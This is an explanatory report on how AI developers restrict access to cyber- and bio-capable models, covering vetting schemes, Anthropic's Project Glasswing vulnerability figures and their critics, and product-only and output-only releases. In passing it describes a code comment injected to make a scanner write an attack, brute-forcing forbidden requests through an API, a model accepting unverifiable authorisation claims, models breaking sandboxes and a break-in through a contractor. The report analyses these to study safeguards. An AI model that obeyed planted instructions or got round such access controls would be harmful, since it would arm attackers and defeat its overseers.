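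A model that refuses less can be worse at some tasks. In another OpenAI test, in which models had to find and report flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A security team may therefore want the general model for finding and explaining flaws, and the Cyber model for work the general model refuses.

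OpenAI has also made the conditions stricter for newer models. According to its current guide to Daybreak, Blue members get fewer refusals when they use GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they get the standard safeguards and need Red access to change them. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red, and its API accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. Even after approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects.

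Daybreak approval covers only internal work. Companies that want to build the models into security services for customers can join a separate partner program, which OpenAI has opened to firms such as Accenture. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so it may favour a company that protects thousands of others over an equally trustworthy one that protects only itself.

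GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's series of models for the life sciences, has its own approval scheme. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the first users in April included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI reserved access for organisations that did legitimate research, aimed to improve human health and had strong security. The concern was that someone could use a biologically trained model to help design a dangerous pathogen. In September, OpenAI ended the preview and opened the scheme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

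OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology and requires a further review. Organisations in Discovery have passed fewer checks, and OpenAI monitors them more strictly. Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan, which does not include the API. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of its university.

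### Is every limit about safety?

The word "limited" can be misleading, because a limited release may eventually reach hundreds of organizations. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described the model's cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. Google gave it first to selected cyber defenders, with more to follow through its Fairwind Program. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a German news report, the program has more than 650 partners. Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they may not pass the access on. Users must log in securely, and their use is recorded.

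These conditions and the choice of first users suggest that Google wanted to give defenders time with the model before it became widely available. Google promised developers and consumers access "as soon as possible" but gave no date. It began the wider release 13 days after the announcement.

Most of the remaining limits had little to do with misuse. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reports that consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month. To use the model in Google Search, they also had to be at least 18, live in a supported country and stay within a daily limit. Businesses and developers could use it at API prices that would double on 1 December. None of these conditions required users to explain what they wanted the model for.

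If someone who was refused access could get it by buying a bigger subscription, the limit is commercial. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee Daybreak access, which makes safety a more plausible explanation for that limit. Some conditions have more than one purpose. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes Fairwind as a program for trusted Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Vetting them may reduce misuse, but reserving places for cloud customers also helps Google's business.

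Outsiders know much less about how a company chooses approved users when it does not publish its criteria. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* describes a security model that Google announced in July for governments and trusted partners, but gives no criteria for selecting them. An organisation that Google left out would not know whether Google thought it was dangerous, had weak security, or was not an important enough customer.

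### How can an approval scheme fail?

The developer can misjudge an applicant, because identity documents and certificates show who people are and what they can do, but little about what they intend. If the developer rejects more doubtful applicants, it will also reject more people with honest intentions.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for access and 10 of them plan an attack. A review that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest applicants will admit one attacker and turn away 99 honest people. A stricter review might catch the last attacker but refuse 30% of the honest applicants, or 297 people. Whether the stricter review is worthwhile depends on how much harm one attacker could do before the developer noticed and how much good the extra 198 people would have done.

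If a developer approves someone it should have rejected, the model may not stop the misuse. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. For example, an approved user could claim to have a hospital's permission for a practice attack, and the model would have no reliable way to check. Recording and reviewing use therefore remains important after approval. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity checks and questions about intended use will not prevent every misuse.

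Even a good review of an applicant gives no protection if somebody else uses the account, whether it was stolen or shared. Secure logins make theft harder, and replacing an API key every seven days limits how long a stolen key remains useful, though a thief could still find many flaws in a week. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December. In a 2025 report on earlier safeguards, Anthropic also described paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked login details. The deliberate sharing that Solaiman warned about is harder to stop, because the developer has to detect it from the requests.

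A company that provides access to a restricted model may have good security while one of its contractors does not. In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in through a contractor's systems and guessed the model's online location. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems.

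Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor, and that information from an earlier leak helped the group find the model. According to that account, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously since the release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The incident is stronger evidence of weak access controls than of the harm such access can cause. The group got in without approval, so the scheme could fail even if Anthropic judged every applicant correctly. The case also shows that a developer can revoke access only if it knows someone is using the model.

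A scheme also fails when it keeps out the people it is meant to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Some defenders can solve this by applying for a higher tier. Others may do honest work but lack the certificates, recent clients or registered business that a reviewer wants to see.

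Delay can also cause harm. If the hospital discovers an intruder today, a decision in two days may come too late, and a two-week review is even more likely to. Anthropic reduces this problem by giving applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for during the review. A hospital that expects to need the model in an emergency should therefore apply in advance, and ask its administrator to switch on the access and test it.

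## What did the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

Anthropic's approval schemes grew out of its April 2026 decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it could find unknown software flaws and write exploits (working attacks) for them without human help. The requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks, were not the reason. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

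### From 50 partners to a public version

On 7 April, Anthropic offered the model to the members of Project Glasswing, who could use it only for cybersecurity. The launch page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: nine technology or security companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

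The published examples included flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that testing tools had run five million times. Maintainers repaired both. But Anthropic said in a technical post that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so it would not describe them.

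For roughly the first six weeks, partners also had to keep their findings inside the program, so outside organisations could benefit from partners' repairs but not from their warnings. Anthropic told Quartz (2026) that partners had pushed for this rule because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. In May, under pressure from lawmakers and others who thought smaller organisations were losing out, Anthropic began letting partners share findings with open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards.

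On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the limited release, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, it said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Later that month, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers. The US government also issued a directive on access in June.

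### What had the partners found by May?

The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

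Mozilla's result is more informative than the total because it counts flaws that were fixed. It is not a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic did not say how many findings from the partners as a group were false alarms, or how many flaws they had fixed.

The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects. It flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. More than a quarter of the flaws checked were therefore real but less serious than the model had estimated.

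Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate from the checked findings to all 6,202 findings and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones, which may be wrong if reviewers checked the most convincing findings first.

By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. One patched flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

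### Why was repair slower than discovery?

After the model reports a flaw, a reviewer has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report. The maintainer then has to write and release a fix. A hospital that uses the software is still not protected until it installs the update. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people.

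Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it gives little information about unpatched flaws.

Anthropic said the number of repairs was low because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days its disclosure policy allowed, some repaired flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Later figures show that timing was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities by 22 May, and the 90 days for the last of them ended on 20 August. In early September it counted 421 patches. Even if all of these fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they covered only about a quarter of those flaws.

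Companies that scanned their own code fixed flaws faster. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product for businesses, had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it within three weeks of its launch. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview. A company can repair its own software without waiting for an outside reviewer or a volunteer, and this seems to have mattered more than the model's capability.

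Anthropic last updated its dashboard of open-source results on 2 November. The table compares the November figures with those from May, but the May column includes only flaws rated high or critical, while the November column includes flaws of any severity found by any Claude model.

| Stage | 22 May, high or critical only | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 6,202 | 37,966 |
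| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many had not had long to respond, since more than half of the reports had entered Anthropic's public records after early September. Anthropic had sent 1,862 of the 5,087 reports after an outside check and the other 3,225 without one. Checking was not the only bottleneck, because reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws and up to about 4,100 of those may still have been unreported.

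In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings to maintainers who ask for them and leaves the maintainers to check them. The software industry has also tried to share the work. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that in June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a joint security response team for critical open-source projects.

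According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Because only some partners had answered its survey, Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. This estimate is weak because the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. The totals also don't show how many flaws were repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing what they found.

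### Schneier's criticism

In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us* that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly, but argued that the public could not judge its decision from a few spectacular successes. Anthropic had reported 89% agreement between the severity ratings given by the model and by Anthropic's contractors, across 198 findings. Schneier wanted to know how often the model flagged code that had no flaws.

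The May update largely answered that for serious flaws in open-source software. But Schneier (2026) was still not satisfied. He wrote in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

Anthropic says it withholds details of flaws because they would help attackers until users have installed a fix. This is a good reason not to describe an unpatched flaw, but it does not explain why the company could not publish the total number of flaws its partners had fixed, which would not help an attacker.

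Schneier also said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In April he had noted that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This is evidence that the gap was narrower than it seemed, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it. Anthropic said in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones.

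The evidence that Mythos Preview outperformed other models is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Schneier reported in his April essay that it turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two. XBOW, an independent security company, also called the model a significant step up on its test of website attacks. Schneier was probably right that people exaggerated the model's lead in finding ordinary flaws, but that does not undermine Anthropic's main reason for restricting it, which included its ability to attack.

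### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, has followed the project in more detail. Its researcher Patrick Garrity began by looking for CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. In April, VulnCheck found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators, and only one explicitly tied to Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) raised the count to 442 in November, about 0.5% of all CVEs published that year. Poireault (2026) covered the report in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and noted that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. Anthropic's side of the argument therefore comes mainly from its dashboard and policies.

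VulnCheck claimed that Anthropic had found 37,966 flaws but that only 217 had been fixed, 15 of them since September. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches, 208 more than in early September. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic marks a finding as fixed in the ledger only when it publishes the details, which can be weeks after the patch. Most of the 37,966 findings had also not reached a maintainer, so that total is the wrong number to compare with repairs. KIberblick compared the criticism with the dashboard and concluded that part of it was sound and part relied on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support.

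Garrity's point about the records is stronger. Garrity (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that the dashboard and ledger did not match. Anthropic should explain why it has two figures for repairs, one almost three times the other.

**False alarms.** Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its reviewers checked were real. VulnCheck doubts this because Anthropic has also marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Anthropic says it counts a finding as real if the reviewing firm confirms the bug, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer decides not to fix it. This definition explains the duplicates but not necessarily the withdrawals. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

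The rate can look very different to a maintainer, as it did for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg, who maintains curl, describes receiving 45 reports in one email from Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic had rated one flaw as medium severity and the rest as low. According to VulnCheck, curl later decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. By curl's own standard, six of the 25 reports it had decided on, or 24%, were vulnerabilities, though some of the other 19 may still have been real bugs. The two rates also describe different kinds of report, because Anthropic's reviewers concentrate on the most serious findings. But curl's volunteers had to check every report they received, and other maintainers who receive reports from OSS Scanner have the same job.

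Garrity's September analysis compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude overestimated severity. A count of serious flaws is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who rated them.

**Disclosure.** Each ledger entry starts as a hash, a code calculated from the description of a flaw. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the text. The hash cannot show whether the flaw is real or serious.

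In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. Garrity also thought the policy contradicted itself. Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or once a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but also to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two rules are compatible if Anthropic first warns people that a flaw exists and only later explains how it works, which gives users time to update. The missed deadlines are harder to defend. Anthropic did not update the ledger between its launch on 22 May and early September.

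Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to share details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch is released if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also says it will pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers will also shorten their limit, to 30 days in 2028. Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow vendors and warn users sooner, but they are risky for projects that cannot fix flaws that quickly.

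### How long was the head start?

A head start is the time defenders have a capability before it becomes widely available. For the first partners, it began some weeks before 7 April. When it ended depends on what counts as widely available.

Anyone could use a model of this class once Anthropic launched Fable 5, between 8 and 12 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, but the public did not get all of its hacking ability. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its public models as blocking most cybersecurity work. The restriction on Anthropic's own models therefore effectively continued for attackers who could not get around those safeguards. A small group had evaded the restriction on its first day by getting into Mythos Preview through a contractor.

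The head start over leading rivals lasted about seven months at most and probably less. OpenAI announced its own restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, though the two models may not have been equally capable. In September, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which was rated "Critical". By November, an upcoming OpenAI model had written 948 working exploits for the core of the Linux operating system in a single run. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that each exploit gave full control of a machine and that the run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit. The model also produced a patch for every flaw.

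It is less clear whether open-weight models, which attackers can run without any outside safeguards, had caught up by December. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued in the spring that restricting Mythos only gained time, because Chinese developers had repeatedly matched American models within months. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

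Some defenders also had a shorter head start than others. The 150 organisations that joined in June had at most four weeks before Fable 5 came out. A hospital that never joined had to rely on its suppliers. It may have gained nothing if its medical devices used unusual software that none of the partners examined.

### What would have happened without the restriction?

The effect of the restriction can only be judged indirectly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. If the company had done so on 7 April without strong safeguards, attackers could have used the model to search the same software as defenders, when over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Maintainers have to repair every flaw and then wait for users to update, because an attacker needs only one useful flaw. This is a good argument that the restriction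 reduced risk, but it doesn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

VulnCheck takes the small number of attacks as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. Just Security says attackers have historically exploited 5–6% of discovered flaws, which would be 22 to 27 of the 442. The low rate alone doesn't show whether the flaws were of little use to attackers, maintainers fixed them in time, which was Glasswing's purpose, or attackers had not yet had long to exploit the newer ones.

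Other people would have found some of the flaws anyway. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and Aisle had found and fixed one in OpenSSL, a widely used security library, well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg thought that someone else would probably have found the 45 flaws in curl, since many people now have capable models and tools. Restricting Mythos gave little protection against flaws like these, because an attacker could have used a public model too. The restriction mattered more for flaws that only Mythos could find or turn into a working attack, but nobody has published a count of those.

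Anthropic could also have kept the model to itself until the safeguards were ready. Attackers would have had no more access than under Glasswing, and probably less, since the break-in came through a contractor. But the partners would have lost weeks of use. Mozilla's 271 repairs are the clearest measure of that loss, though Mozilla could have found some of the same flaws with Opus 4.6.

The gain was smaller for open-source projects. On 2 November, as far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had still not patched about 4,460 of the flaws it had reported to them. Attackers using public models could already find some of these. Until maintainers patch the rest, users now depend on the safeguards around models like Fable and Astra to keep attackers from using those models to find them.

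## How can a developer release products but not the model?

Since 21 August 2026, companies have been able to use Mythos without going through Anthropic's approval process, but only to scan their own code. Anthropic built the model into Claude Security, a scanner for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, but the risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a repair or a security alert.

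### What can a product restrict?

The most important restriction is on the tasks users can give the model. For example, a code scanner lets users start a scan but doesn't let them write the instruction to the model.

The designer can also restrict the input, for instance by accepting only code from a repository (where a team keeps its program online). The designer can limit what the model may do while it works. A scanner has to read code, but not change it or browse the internet. The product can check the output before anyone sees it, and might pass on only a flaw's location, a severity rating and a suggested repair. Finally, the developer can stop other software from connecting to the model, because an attacker could use such a connection to automatically send thousands of versions of a forbidden request until one got through.

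A product usually needs several of these restrictions, because each has gaps. For example, a user could add a comment to the code that tells the model to ignore the scan and write an attack. The product can't just delete all comments, because they help the model understand the program. But if the product returns only a location and a rating, the user never sees the attack. A product that returns paragraphs of explanation gives less protection.

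Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products. The companies' customers will use an interface designed for one task and receive only the result, such as a list of repairs. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within that task. Because the partners design part of each product, Anthropic also depends on them to get the restrictions right.

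### What can a customer ask of Claude Security?

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples has an Enterprise plan. An administrator turns on Claude Security and can connect up to eight repositories. A Mythos model reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how the software runs, who can reach it and which risks the hospital accepts. It then looks for flaws, reviews its own findings, and keeps scanning as the code changes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Claude Security now uses that version.

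The table draws on Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a guide for customers.

| What the hospital wants | Can it get this? | Which model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in its own code | Yes | Mythos |
| Learn how an attacker would exploit a flaw | Yes, as part of each finding | Mythos |
| Discuss a finding in the project's chat | Yes | One the hospital chooses from its usual models |
| Write and apply a repair | Yes, in Claude Code, after a person approves it | The hospital's usual models |
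| Get a working attack from Mythos | No, the scanner has no function for this | None |
| Scan another company's code | The terms forbid it | None |
| Send Mythos requests from its own software | No, the API handles only projects and findings | None |

If the hospital asked for a working attack in the chat, the request would go to one of its ordinary models. Fable's classifiers block that kind of request (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A security team that needs Mythos to write attacks still has to apply to the Cyber Verification Program.

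The hospital gains something from having Mythos run the scan. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 published flaws, and Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% even without its safeguards. That is a difference of about 150 flaws. The models may have seen some of these flaws in training, so Mythos's lead on unknown flaws could be larger or smaller.

Anthropic does not offer Mythos in the version of its scanner that gives customers more control. Anthropic's *Claude Security* explains that a plugin can run scans inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but only with the models already in the customer's account. Mythos scans run on Anthropic's own service, which keeps a record of them because customers can't switch off data retention in Claude Security. This rule is stricter than the one for using Mythos directly, where some organisations in the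 Cyber Verification Program can keep an existing exemption from data retention.

The rule against scanning other people's code is harder to enforce. An owner connects a repository on GitHub, a popular host for code, by installing Anthropic's app. For most other hosts, the customer enters an address and a token that can read the repository. Neither step proves that the customer owns the code. An intruder who has stolen the hospital's code could put it in a new repository and scan it there. The intruder could automate this, because a customer's software can create projects through the API. The intruder would need an Enterprise account and would leave evidence with Anthropic, which probably discourages many criminals but would not stop one with a stolen account.

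### Should developers sell services instead of access?

The idea predates these products. *More money with less risk*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone with a uniquely powerful model should sell what the model makes. According to the post, a drug is more profitable and less dangerous than a general tool for designing drugs.

The post estimates that a line of working code cost about $2 from a fast professional programmer in the US and $0.00002 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 100,000 times less. OpenAI was therefore giving most of the value to its customers. The gap is now smaller: at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens and the post's rate of ten tokens per line, a line costs $0.0004, or 5,000 times less than the programmer's. The true gap is narrower still because customers also pay for the text the model generates while reasoning.

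But to turn code into a finished product, someone still has to find customers, agree on what they need, check the work and maintain it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so a company that sold such work would have to improve or refuse more than half of it. The post assumes a reliable model, and its advice becomes stronger as models get closer to that.

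Commenters also disputed the post's price of $100,000 to $200,000 for a simple app. One thought even $40,000 was too much for a basic app, and preferred building one product for many customers over building custom apps. The post's author agreed that the best plan depended on the model and the company, but thought custom work was an easier way to start.

Claude Security doesn't follow the post's pricing advice. Anthropic charges customers for the tokens they use, with no platform fee, rather than charging what a human security firm would for the same review. This is only one product, still in testing, and Anthropic may have priced it to attract customers. But it shows that a company can sell a service for safety reasons without earning the large margins the post predicts.

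The post also warns that a developer could be liable for whatever a general model builds. Selling the finished work doesn't obviously solve this. If an app leaks patient records, the company that designed and sold it may find it harder to blame the customer than one that only provided a model.

The post's safety claims are most convincing on everyday misuse, because people who can't write instructions for a model can't ask it for spam, personalised scams or hacking tools. Claude Security relies on the same principle.

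Its other claims are weaker:

- **Copycats.** The post expects direct access to inspire imitators. A product does give rivals fewer answers to train on, but impressive results also attract imitators. OpenAI announced a restricted security model within about a week of Mythos Preview, which almost nobody outside Anthropic's partners could use.
- **Theft.** Hackers may pay less attention to a model that its developer doesn't advertise. But a developer has to advertise its products, and the group that got into Mythos Preview on its first day did so while the model was closed to the public.
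- **Runaway agents.** A product can stop customers from trying to make the model copy itself to other computers. The developer's own staff still run the model, often with more freedom than a customer would have.
- **Recklessness.** The post suggests that researchers at a product company would be too busy to push for ever more general AI. It offers no evidence for this, and a company whose products all depend on one model has a strong reason to improve it.

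The post recommends keeping the model secret for a while, for instance by slowly publishing proofs of famous problems before revealing that a machine wrote them. Secrecy might keep thieves away, but it would also prevent outsiders from noticing a danger. It would protect the public only if the owner had good intentions, and the post includes a joke that anyone whose AI could secretly edit bank balances should edit their own instead of selling the tool.

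### What can outsiders do with results alone?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by a new internal model but did not release the model. It had started training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on roughly 9% of the problems it was given.

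Anthropic followed with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 November and that the team behind Lean then verified it. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Output-only release restricts outsiders more than any product does. Mathematicians could use the October model's theorems, but nobody outside OpenAI could send the model a request or use its other abilities to plan an attack or design a pathogen.

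They could also check many of them without trusting the company, because OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean. Experts are still needed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that such a proof is highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem. The computer confirms that the argument proves the formal statement, but a person often has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

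Mathematicians objected for a different reason. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which is independent but which OpenAI helped to assemble, collected more than 600 responses from the field before it published its advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains that mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand the argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. Authors of important papers also give talks and answer questions. When an AI writes a proof, there may be no one who can do any of this. The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

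OpenAI drew on the group's advice about publication but rejected that request. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* argued that testing internal models helps the company build tools for scientists. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and estimated that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. It also released statistics on the problems the model had attempted, which makes it harder to report only the successes. But some mathematicians doubted that they could build on the results without the model, TechSpot reports. They also could not choose which problem the model would attempt next.

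OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, so it did not present the restriction as permanent. Huxiu quotes an insider who saw the papers as a rehearsal for publishing results while keeping models private. Both accounts could be true, because the company could have learned something about both releasing models and keeping them private.

### Why did scientists object to AlphaFold 3?

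A proof is unusually easy to check, but biologists had more trouble checking AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. In May 2024 the journal *Nature* published a paper on the model without its code, and DeepMind offered the model to researchers through a free website. Users could enter a protein and get a predicted structure, but the site limited daily predictions and banned commercial use. It also accepted only a set list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

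Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter criticising the decision. They could look at individual predictions, but to test the paper's claims properly they needed to run the model on large sets of examples and examine how it worked. Scientists can't tell whether a predicted structure is right just by looking at it, and a laboratory experiment to check it can take months.

In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only. By then other groups had built similar models, including one that the start-up Chai Discovery published in September. Releasing only the website had therefore delayed outside checking by about six months, but other groups had a similar capability after little more than four. AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence about safety restrictions, because DeepMind also had commercial reasons to limit access. It does show that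 scientists can find a tool useful every day and still be unable to judge the science behind it.

### What if the result itself is dangerous?

Releasing only a model's outputs is riskier when they involve cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Unlike a proof about prime numbers, a description of how to break a widely used encryption method could help any intruder who reads it.

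In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic findings by Mythos Preview in some detail. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other was an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither affected any system in use, so the details gave criminals nothing to attack immediately. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the system, so anyone with the code could easily confirm that it recovered secret keys. The AES result was much harder to verify because it only made an attack faster.

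In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic mathematics that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

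This was less than a full output-only release, because the companies withheld the output as well as the model. They published a conclusion that defenders could act on, that they should move sooner to post-quantum cryptography. It is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

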